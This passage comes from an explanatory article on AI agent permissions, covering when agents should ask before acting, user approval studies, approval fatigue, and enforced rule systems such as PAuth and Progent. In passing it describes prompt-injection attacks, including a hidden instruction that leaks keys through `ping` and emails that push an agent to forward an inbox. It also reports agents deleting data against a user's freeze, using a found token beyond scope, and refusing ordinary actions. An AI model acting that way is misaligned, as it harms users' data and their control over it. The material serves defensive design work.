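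Models are good at spotting a missing fact when someone points out the gap. Twelve of Pochampally's scenarios proposed an action that lacked a necessary fact, and ten models asked for it in all 600 trials. They are worse at stopping to ask in the middle of a job. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details such as error messages from 500 real software bug reports and gave the shortened reports to coding agents. The agents hardly ever asked for the details unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to ask, their performance rose by up to 74%, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89% of the score it got with the full reports. These models are old, but Pu and colleagues saw a similar recovery in LHAW when a newer agent could ask a user.

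Some questions in Ambig-SWE were about things the agent could have looked up, such as which files needed changing. Most models solved more bugs when told which files to change, but Qwen 3 Coder often searched the code again and did slightly worse. An agent can save the user's time by looking for facts before asking, but it usually can't look up whether it has permission.

### When a question is worth its cost

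A simple rule weighs the risk of acting against the trouble of asking. Let $p$ be the chance that the reading the agent would act on is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of asking. An agent that acts at once has an expected loss of $p \times L$. An agent that asks pays $c$ and, if the user answers correctly, avoids that loss. So it should ask when

$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the researcher doesn't want some of the artifacts deleted, and that dealing with a question takes 2 minutes. If the deletion is permanent and recreating the results would take 200 minutes, the expected loss is 60 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the bucket keeps deleted files for a week and restoring them takes 5 minutes, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so the agent should go ahead.

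Dividing $c$ by $L$ gives the chance of error above which asking is worthwhile. This threshold is 40% for the recoverable deletion but only 1% for the permanent one, so before a permanent deletion an agent should ask even if it is 98% sure what the researcher meant. The agent can't work this out if the tool description leaves out whether deletions are permanent.

The idea of asking only when unsure predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in between, LookOut asked the user. Users could set the two thresholds.

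Doing nothing is a useful option for the cleanup agent too. It can leave the doubtful artifacts alone and list them at the end. Suppose that deleting them later by hand would cost the researcher 5 minutes, which is wasted effort only in the 70% of cases where the agent had read the request correctly. The expected costs, in minutes, are:

| Option | Permanent deletion | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|
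| Delete now | 60 | 1.5 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the artifacts and list them | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the researcher has gone to lunch and the job has to wait an hour for an answer, asking takes far longer than 2 minutes. When the deletion would be permanent, leaving the artifacts in place is then the choice that loses the least time.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapted a more general version of the rule for language-model agents. The value of a question $q$ is the expected improvement in the agent's decision:

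$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

Here $b$ is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, $b_y$ is its belief after hearing the answer $y$, and $V$ is the expected value of the best action under a given belief. The agent picks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and stops asking when none does. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however unsure the agent is. For example, the agent doesn't need to know whether "100 to 120" includes ticket 120 if that ticket has no artifacts. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark built on this principle, in which a solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

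Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the experimenters supplied the stakes, such as 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a correctly guessed animal. A cleanup agent has to estimate both the chance of a mistake and the damage it would do.

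The agent may also be able to act first and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this option in the calculation. Correcting the result afterwards works for a badly sorted folder, but not for a permanent deletion.

### What the rule leaves out

If the agent doesn't notice a second reading, it will set $p$ near zero and never ask. The rule is therefore least useful for omissions, the gaps agents are worst at noticing.

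The calculation above also counts only the researcher's time. If the agent deletes the colleague's nine artifacts, the colleague bears the loss but isn't in the conversation. The agent can add that loss to $L$, but the researcher, who answers the question, may care less about it than the colleague would. The researcher may not even be entitled to approve the deletion, in which case the agent has to ask the colleague.

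Not everybody wants permission to depend on expected cost. Under this rule, an agent could change anything without asking as long as the change was easy to repair. Codex's checker similarly let through poorly authorized actions that it rated low-risk. A user who wants to be asked regardless of expected cost has to say so separately.

Finally, the rule assumes that the user reads the question and answers it correctly. If the user catches a mistake only with probability $r$, the agent should ask when $r \times p \times L > c$. Suppose the researcher is distracted and catches a wrong deletion with probability $r = 0.6$. Asking about the permanent deletion is still worthwhile, since it takes 2 minutes and saves an expected 36, but an expected loss of 24 minutes remains. Asking many questions probably lowers $r$, so $c$ should also include how much each question reduces the effectiveness of the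 next.

### What models do in DelegationBench

DelegationBench tests how models make this choice. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in a single feature: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether it is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes to move a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

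Three computer science students labeled each scenario, and ten models judged each one five times. The models' judgments matched the students' majority label 50.6% to 73.4% of the time.

Pochampally also wrote a three-line keyword rule. It asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of the scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, whereas the models responded in the expected direction in 22 to 34. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so the comparison with the models isn't fair. Still, the result shows that a method can score well on agreement while missing most of the differences that should change its decision. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite,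 the model with the highest agreement, did not respond to higher stakes in any of the 12 pairs that varied them.

The models reacted most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. When the user hadn't, the share of trials in which the models chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Most students still favored acting in 8 of those 12 scenarios. In one of them, the user asks only for a review of calendar conflicts and the agent proposes to move a meeting. Most students would have let the agent move it, but every model chose not to act.

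Making an action irreversible lowered the models' rate of acting by 17 to 63 points. This is the direction the cost rule recommends, but the size of the effect is uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way, such as whether the user would lose money.

#### The students often disagreed

All three students chose the same response for only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Two of them agreed on another 70, and all three differed on the remaining 7. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.54 out of 1 on whether to act and 0.44 on the exact response. A model's response that differs from the majority label may therefore match a reasonable minority answer.

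Two deliberately borderline scenarios concerned storage cleanup. Across all trials, the models chose to act 54% of the time in one and 12% in the other. Most of the students would have asked for permission in both.

#### The wording of the question changes the answer

Pochampally put 48 of the scenarios to the models in five formats, including a menu, the same menu in a different order, a policy-style version, and an open question. Changing the format shifted how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, the most affected model, and up to 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, the least affected. A developer who tests a model with a single menu may mistake an effect of the menu for caution. Varying the order of the options takes little effort, and it brought every model's answers at least slightly closer to the students' votes.

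#### Models ask less when they do the work

The same 48 scenarios then became tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. They could put a question to the user at any point, but all ten asked for permission less often than they had recommended it when judging. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Asked for permission when judging | Asked for permission when acting |
|---|---|---|
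| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |

The cause of the drop is unclear because several things changed at once. The models no longer saw a proposed action and had to construct their own, they answered in a different format, and the prompt didn't mention permission. An agent that builds its own tool call could also choose a safer one and have less to ask about. That probably explains little of the drop, because two reviewers judged that about 95% of the calls did what the original proposal would have done.

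The gap makes it risky to rely on a model's own account of when it would ask. It may also help explain why agents in AuthorizationBench so often went ahead without asking, even though they were more likely to stay in scope when they consulted the user.

#### Explicit rules nearly close the gap

Pochampally also gave three models written policies that determined the correct decision in each case. The models' accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was 97.3% to 100%. They made six errors, all of them unnecessary questions. The same models made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from a test of online retail support, with working tools.

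These were short, simple cases, and results might be worse in a long job full of distractions. Still, a sentence that states when to ask is easy to add, and these results suggest it works better than relying on the model's judgment.

### What people approve

Even an agent that asks at the right moment depends on how the person answers. Yan studied this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were out of scope, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

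One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model approved some actions automatically and passed the rest to the user. The remaining participants first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Permission design | People | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
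|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model reviews each action first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user writes rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer out-of-scope actions than approving everything, and 14.5 points fewer than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

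The rules were weak because participants put off most decisions by choosing "ask". They chose it for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Participants then had to decide on 199 out-of-scope actions under the "ask" rules, and they approved 133. Only 15 more went through automatically under "allow" rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two out-of-scope actions and nothing useful, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was understandable, because they didn't know what would come up that day.

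It is harder to explain why people with rules approved so much. They approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Some difference is expected because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all out-of-scope actions went through in the group with rules, counting those that triggered no prompt. People who chose "ask" may feel that they have already been careful, but the study can't test this.

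#### Was the approval a mistake?

Yan counts an action as out of scope if the assigned task didn't call for it, but the action becomes authorized once the user knowingly approves it. Among the people with rules, 31 saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight. All of them approved the call, and they may simply have thought it was a good idea. A lower blocking rate therefore partly means that people approved more actions the task didn't call for.

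Other approvals look less deliberate. Before the day began, participants said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant was later prompted about an action they had answered "never" to, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants with rules also approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet in 17 of 29 prompts, compared with 12 of 34 among those asked to approve every action. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is poor evidence of protection.

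#### Limits of the study

The money, messages and files were not real, and the session took about 11 minutes. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, or less careful after months of prompts. The four categories were also very broad. More people might have committed in advance to a narrower rule, such as "never delete anything I didn't create".

The group with rules filled up slowly, so Yan assigned the last recruits to it without randomizing. Excluding these recruits gives similar differences of 25.0 and 19.0 points, but leaves only 16 people in that group.

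The comparison probably also makes automated review look better than it is. Yan ran the reviewing model once before the study, and it referred all seven out-of-scope actions to the user. The real permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested approved more than half of such actions when the request left the scope open. With a checker like that, many out-of-scope actions would not have reached the user.

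### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Yan's results don't fit a simple version of this, because the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of out-of-scope actions. But 18 prompts is a small number compared with the hundreds a user would have to answer in the sessions that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes.

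That paper examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that the way users review actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports involved both). Prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Reading that prompt more carefully wouldn't make the user much safer. Incident reports like these can't show how often approving without reading causes harm.

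*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks more often can be less safe. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who clicks "approve" for the three-hundredth time. As an invented example, suppose one system flags only 60% of bad actions but sends so few prompts that the user catches 90% of those flagged, which stops 54% of all bad actions. Another system flags every bad action along with hundreds of harmless ones, and the tired user stops only 30% of the bad ones.

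A user also has less attention to spare than a professional reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person approving the steps is also trying to do their own work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight. Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be replacing approval with supervision. Supervision works for slow, reversible jobs, but the agent that followed the junctions deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

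Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and then surveyed 115. Participants said their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Trust and time pressure affected how closely they looked. These are self-reports, and Yan's participants show how far what people say beforehand can differ from what they later click. Still, the paper sensibly recommends that prompts make clear whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single step. If they can reject only the step, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder may propose another command with the same effect.

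### Alternatives to constant prompts

Michael and Roesner found that in spring 2026, the five commercial agents they examined mostly relied either on frequent prompts or on an automated reviewer that users could hardly see into or adjust. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permissions covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. Codex let users turn automated review on or off, but only for all tools together.

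Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 systems, most of them from research papers, and found more variety. Six let people write permissions in ordinary language, and another five inferred permissions from the request and other context, without rules from the user. Ordinary language is easier than a formal policy, but it can bring back the vague wording that caused the trouble. Inferring permissions saves the most effort, but the user may never learn what the system inferred. Only 6 of the 21 clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did.

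#### Predicting the user's answer

An agent could also learn from a user's past decisions and answer permission requests on their behalf. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with which tools. A system that combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people predicted that person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It granted 15.2% of the requests that the person would have refused.

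When the system answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered just 25.9% of the requests. The user would still have to answer the other three-quarters, which limits how much fatigue the system could prevent.

These figures come from the easier cases, because Wu and colleagues tested the system only on decisions that people had marked as "always share" or "never share". About 69% of those decisions were "always share", so a system that granted everything would have been right that often. The prediction system's accuracy was only 66.9% without any history of the user's decisions, and rose to 77.7% after it saw decisions from one to four queries.

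A more basic problem is that accurate predictions can reproduce people's mistakes. When a tool didn't need a piece of data but participants believed it did, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Even when they recognized the data was unnecessary, they shared it more than a third of the time. A system trained on such answers would learn to overshare. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just have been tired.

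Yan suggests a compromise in which the system detects a pattern and proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the system could offer to allow those and still ask about new recipients. For reversible actions, a short countdown could let the user cancel without requiring an answer. Nobody in Yan's study tried either idea, but both would reduce prompts for routine decisions.

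### Asking about the forty artifacts

Under per-action approval, the researcher's original request could produce forty prompts, each showing a path that includes neither the owner nor the environment. The fourteen that matter would look the same as the other twenty-six. A single question would be easier to answer well:

> I found 40 artifacts for tickets 100 to 120. Of these, 26 are yours and in development, 9 belong to a colleague and are in development, and 5 are in production, where live services depend on them. Deleting them is permanent. May I delete your 26? I will leave the other 14 in place.

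If the researcher answers with a plain "yes", the agent knows exactly what it may delete. The same answer would be ambiguous if the agent had asked, "Should I delete all of them or only yours?" The agent doesn't ask for permission to delete the colleague's artifacts because the researcher may not be able to give it. If the researcher and the colleague have agreed to clear out the tickets together, the researcher can say so.

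The team could make this the agent's normal behavior with a rule in its standing instructions:

> Before a permanent deletion, list the objects by owner and environment, and ask once for approval of the whole list. Do not ask before a change that you can undo, if the request covers it and it affects only the user's own files. If nobody answers, leave the objects in place.

The revised request makes a misreading much less likely, but the agent should still ask before a permanent deletion unless the chance of a mistake is below 1%.

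## Turning plain-language permissions into enforced rules

Software checks each call against an enforced rule, so the rule doesn't depend on a model following what it has read, as a clear request, an accurate tool description or a well-timed question does. Unlike a model-based permission checker, the software also gives the same result every time for the same call. But somebody has to write the rule, and it has to match what the user meant.

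### The case for rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. An operating system blocks programs from opening other users' files rather than trusting them to stay out. The paper proposes that a small piece of trusted software check an agent's actions in a way the agent can't bypass. The check works whether the agent is following a hidden instruction from a web page, has lost a rule or has made a mistake. Software that refused all changes to Jason Lemkin's live database during the freeze would have protected it even though the agent disobeyed him.

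An enforced rule can still miss a dangerous action. Claude Code used to require approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out as part of the address that `ping` looked up.

More generally, the paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy captures what the user intended. On a phone, developers can choose an app's permissions from a fixed list because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent's job changes with every request, so each request has to be translated into rules, usually by a single model call that nobody validates. The model still has to resolve any ambiguity in the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a choice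 between plain-language policies that are unreliable and formal languages that users can't use.

Moving the ambiguity is still worthwhile because someone can inspect a translated rule before the agent acts. The rule also applies the same definition of "stale" to all forty artifacts in the researcher's bucket, whereas an agent might interpret the word differently from one deletion to the next.

### Why OAuth scopes are too broad for one task

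Most web services already enforce one kind of rule, the scopes of an OAuth token. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why these scopes don't fit an agent's tasks. A scope grants an operator, such as "transfer", but a task calls for an operation, which is an operator together with its details, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". If a user asks an agent to make that payment, the bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers. Once the user agrees, the token also allows the agent to send $5,000 to somebody else. Better wording wouldn't have prevented this, because the user's request was already clear.

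To restrict payments with narrower scopes, a bank would need a separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient. A newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a permission carry specific values, so a token can be limited to $100 for Bob. Macaroons, another kind of token, can carry conditions such as a maximum amount. Both need the values in advance, and a user who asks an agent to "pay a quarter of my Citi balance" doesn't know the amount yet. A spending limit on all payments doesn't solve this either, because a $500 limit would let the agent pay $499 when the user asked for $100.

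Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, based on a review of 89 sources. They describe the vocabulary of scopes as "API-shaped, not task-shaped" and point out that no standard covers how to translate a request into a structured permission. In the researcher's case, a scope such as `artifacts:delete` would let the agent delete all forty artifacts and everything else in the bucket.

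### PAuth

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which the user's task is the permission. Each service determines from the task which calls to expect and accepts only those. In their main example, a user wants to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is more than $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task digitally, so the agent can't alter it. Citi and Chase both receive the signed text.
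2. At each bank, a model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the task and the list of available tools but no outside data, so a malicious web page can't influence it.
3. Ordinary software, with no model involved, extracts the part of the program that determines each call the bank should receive. Sharma and colleagues call this a slice. Chase's slice is a transfer to the Citi account of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
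4. The software compiles the slice into rules that it can check quickly.
5. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which contains both the value and a record of the call that produced it.
6. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and passes on the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and accepts the transfer.

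If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, the call doesn't match, and Chase asks the user about that exact payment. Chase needs the envelope because it can't trust the agent to report the Citi balance honestly.

#### What the test showed

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 adversarial calls. Most of the tasks came from AgentDojo, an existing test of how agents handle hidden instructions. The adversarial calls changed a value such as a payment's recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth authorized all 100 tasks without asking the user. It authorized none of the adversarial calls automatically, but it would ask the user about each one, so a careless user could still approve it. The model's translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task.

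The perfect score on the tasks depends on their wording. Sharma and colleagues had rewritten any that were vague or pointed to information elsewhere. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 went through without a question. The rewriting involved real decisions:

| Original request | Rewritten request | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Add a new colleague "to the necessary channels" | Add her to the "general" and "random" channels | Which channels are necessary |
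| Update next month's rent payment | Set the payment with the subject "Rent" to 1200.00 | The new amount |
| Add a reminder on October 15 to book a table | Add it from 18:00 to 19:00 | The time |

Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the task has only one meaning. They also assume that the user reviews each task carefully before signing it, that each bank's model translates it correctly, and that a bank tells the truth about its own accounts. They suggest that in everyday use the agent could fill in missing details and highlight them for the user to confirm. The user would then have to notice any that were wrong.

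In PAuth, the 29 unclear tasks triggered questions rather than guesses, which is encouraging. When the translation can't determine a value, it inserts a placeholder that no actual value matches, so the call triggers a question. But this probably works better for a missing detail that the call requires than for a missing limit. A transfer needs an amount, so omitting it leaves an obvious gap in the program. "Delete the artifacts for tickets 100 to 120" translates into a complete program that doesn't restrict deletion by owner. PAuth would insert no placeholder and would authorize deleting all the artifacts, including the colleague's nine.

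This also weakens Sharma and colleagues' argument that translation errors should mostly cause unnecessary questions. They reason that a wrong rule could let a bad call through only if the rule happened to contain the same account number or amount as the call. That is convincing for a payment to one recipient, but a cleanup rule covers a whole set of objects. If the translation drops one condition, the set grows without any such coincidence.

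### Who writes the rule, and when

Other designs put the translation in different hands.

| Design | Who writes the rule | When | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | An organization, a developer or the user | Before any task | They have to be loose enough for every task |
| Rules derived from the task | A model | When the user submits the request | The model can choose a wrong reading and nobody notices |
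| Preapproved templates | An organization | Before any task, with blanks for the user to fill in | No template fits, or the user picks the wrong one |
| A draft that the user confirms | A model, then the user | Just before the agent starts | The user approves a draft that is too wide |

#### Rules over tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) combines the first two designs. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid calls take effect first, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule. After blocking a call, it can end the run, consult the user or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

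An organization can write fixed rules by hand. A model drafts the rest from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules let the agent only search for that email. If the list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, the model proposes rules that also allow reading email and posting to Slack.

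Before such a change takes effect, a solver compares the old and new rules. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current rules allow and $A(P')$ the set that the new ones would allow, the change takes effect automatically when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A change to the rules needs approval unless the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't. If an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model changes the rules to permit this, the solver will still detect that the new rules allow more.

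On AgentDojo, hidden instructions succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent. The first draft of Progent's rules, left unchanged, reduced the rate to 2.5%. Allowing later changes to the rules reduced it to 1.0%, in a setup that approved every change automatically to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of the changes would have needed approval.

These figures cover attacks in which the user's request was always clear and harmless. The solver limits what the agent can gain after the first draft of the rules, but by default nobody reviews that draft. If the draft allows all forty deletions, the solver will not block them later. Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce rules that are too permissive.

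#### Templates and drafts

Surapani and colleagues discuss both templates that an organization approves in advance and draft scopes that the user can approve or narrow. A template for the researcher's team might read, "Delete your own development artifacts for tickets __ to __." Whoever wrote the template had time to think about ownership, so the researcher only has to fill in two numbers. But templates suit only jobs that come up often.

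A draft can cover any job, but whoever writes it has to fill in what the request leaves out. In an example by Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday", and the resulting scope has a maximum price of $1,500, which the user never specified. A limit like that is sensible, but the user should see it, because the cheapest flight might cost $1,600. Seeing the draft may not be enough, since many of Yan's participants approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want.

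The agent shouldn't be able to gain permissions from what it reads while working, no matter who writes the first version of the rules. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a system that turns the request into a contract listing the permitted effects, the operations, the objects they may affect and any values the user specified. Information the agent finds later can fill in details but can't expand what the contract permits. For example, the agent could use the bucket's listing to identify which artifacts belong to ticket 104, but an instruction in the bucket to delete ticket 130 as well would have no effect.

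A translator also needs a way to handle words it can't translate. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) looks up vague names in an organization's records, for example to find which service controls "the robot arm". It also keeps translation separate from the decision to grant access, so a wrong translation doesn't immediately become a permission. In *VIGIL* (2026), the model has to answer "Unsupported" if it can't tie a rule to actions and conditions that the software can check. That would be a good answer for "stale", because otherwise the model would have to invent a cutoff.

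Michael and Roesner found that 12 of the 21 systems they surveyed enforced their rules without relying on a model's judgment, 11 had formally defined policies, and 12 kept the user's effort low, but none did all three. They classified an earlier version of Progent based on its handwritten rules. Progent arguably comes close to doing all three when a model drafts the rules, but the user then has to trust the draft.

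### Translating the same permission several times

One way to check a translation is to repeat it. If a sentence has one clear meaning, a model should produce equivalent rules each time, even if they look different. A solver can test this. Let $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ be two translations and $C$ a set of background facts, such as that a ticket number can't be negative. The translations are equivalent if neither of these can ever be true:

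$$C \wedge \rho_a \wedge \neg\rho_b \qquad\qquad C \wedge \rho_b \wedge \neg\rho_a$$

The first describes a case that translation $a$ allows and translation $b$ doesn't, and the second describes the reverse. If either is possible, the solver returns a specific example.

The researcher's revised request, for instance, covers artifacts that "nobody has opened since June 1, 2026". One translation might require the last opening to be before June 1, and another might also accept June 1 itself. The solver would return an artifact last opened on June 1. The researcher would find this example much easier to decide about than a general warning that the date is ambiguous.

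*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* used this method in May 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the translator, and flagged 12 of 64 dialysis-machine requirements. Several of the differences between translations were about boundaries. One requirement set a limit on air bubbles for blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another set a different limit for "200 to 400 mL/min", so the translations differed at exactly 200. Another required a temperature "within 33 to 40°C", and the translations differed on whether 33 and 40 were acceptable.

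The model then used the solver's examples to rewrite the 12 requirements until the translations matched. Agreement between pairs of translations rose from 44% to 100%. The 44% is hard to interpret because translations of the other 52 requirements agreed fully, so an average over all 64 would be at least 81%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also lists 14 different translations of one requirement, even though the model supposedly translated it only five times. The examples show more convincingly than the 44% figure that the method finds real ambiguities.

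#### What agreement doesn't prove

The 100% shows that the new wording leads the model to one meaning, but not that this meaning is right. The requirement with 14 translations originally specified that a pump delivers a drug to prevent clotting "at the set rate or set volume". In the clarified version, the pump delivers it "at exactly the set rate". The translations now agree because the model removed the volume option. The engineers may have wanted this, but only they can confirm it. The system shows them the final text for review, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't directly measure whether a translation matches the original intent.

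Repeated translations by one model can also share a mistake, and shared omissions are the most worrying kind. With the researcher's original request, the translations would probably differ about what "stale" means, because each needs a cutoff. But if none of them mentions an owner, comparing them won't reveal the omission. The method is therefore better suited to detecting ambiguity and vagueness than underspecification.

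Translating a rule back into plain language gives the user another chance to catch a mistake. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a translated policy. Every relevant requirement in the original has to appear in the rules (coverage), and every rule has to be justified by something in the original (faithfulness). To check faithfulness, the system numbers the original requirements and has each rule translated back without showing the translator the original text, so that the translator can't repeat what the rule was supposed to mean. If the rule for the anti-clotting pump came back without the volume, comparing it with the original would reveal the omission.

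The system also compares the rules' verdicts with those of a model that judges recorded actions from the plain-language policy. The paper describes this as a test of consistency with the model's interpretation. If the original policy omits something, the model's verdicts won't account for it either.

### Losing a condition after the translation

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a correct rule is no use if its conditions are lost before enforcement. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail without specifying the recipient or content. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would still accept a message to Bob, because it never received those conditions.

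They express the requirement as

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ stands for the credentials and checks that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives everything they allow to happen. The function $\alpha$ translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example by working out whose mailbox an address belongs to. The policy must permit everything the system lets through. The mail example fails this condition because the system lets through a message to Bob.

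Checking each call separately isn't always enough. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The same can happen if a purchase times out and the agent retries without knowing the first attempt succeeded. To prevent this, agents need a shared record in which one reserves the only permitted purchase before making it.

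The researcher's team has a simpler version of the first problem. The agent's credential covers the whole bucket, so a rule attached to `delete_artifacts` doesn't protect the bucket if the agent can use the credential from a command line. PocketOS's agent deleted a volume with a token it found in an unrelated file. It would be safer to keep the bucket's credential in the software that enforces the rule, where the agent can't reach it.

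### The cleanup permission as a rule

The researcher's revised request could become this rule, in pseudocode loosely modeled on Progent's format:

```
allow delete_artifacts(path) when
    path is a single artifact, not a folder
    and 100 <= ticket(path) <= 120
    and owner(path) == "rkim"
    and environment(path) == "development"
    and "ranking" in labels(path)
    and last_opened(path) < June 1, 2026

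allow list_artifacts(path)

block every other call
```

The enforcing software has to look up the owner, environment, labels and date in the bucket's records, because the path doesn't contain them and the agent could get them wrong. If a record is missing, the condition fails and the software blocks the deletion. The last line also keeps the agent from changing an artifact's owner and then deleting it.

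Writing the rule settled two points that the request had left open. Ticket 120 is included, and an artifact that somebody opened on June 1 is safe. The first condition was added to the request's terms because deleting a folder removes everything inside it. Without that condition, the agent could delete a folder that belongs to the researcher but contains some of the colleague's files.

Suppose the agent decides that the colleague's results for ticket 107 are obviously junk and calls `delete_artifacts` with the path `experiments/ticket-107/run-2`. The owner isn't `rkim`, so the software blocks the call regardless of how the agent interpreted the request or how confident it was.

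Suppose `experiments/ticket-112/run-1` is the model the team plans to use as the baseline for its next experiment. It belongs to the researcher, is in development, and has the `ranking` label. Nobody has opened it since April because the next experiment hasn't started. It meets every condition, so the software lets the agent delete it permanently.

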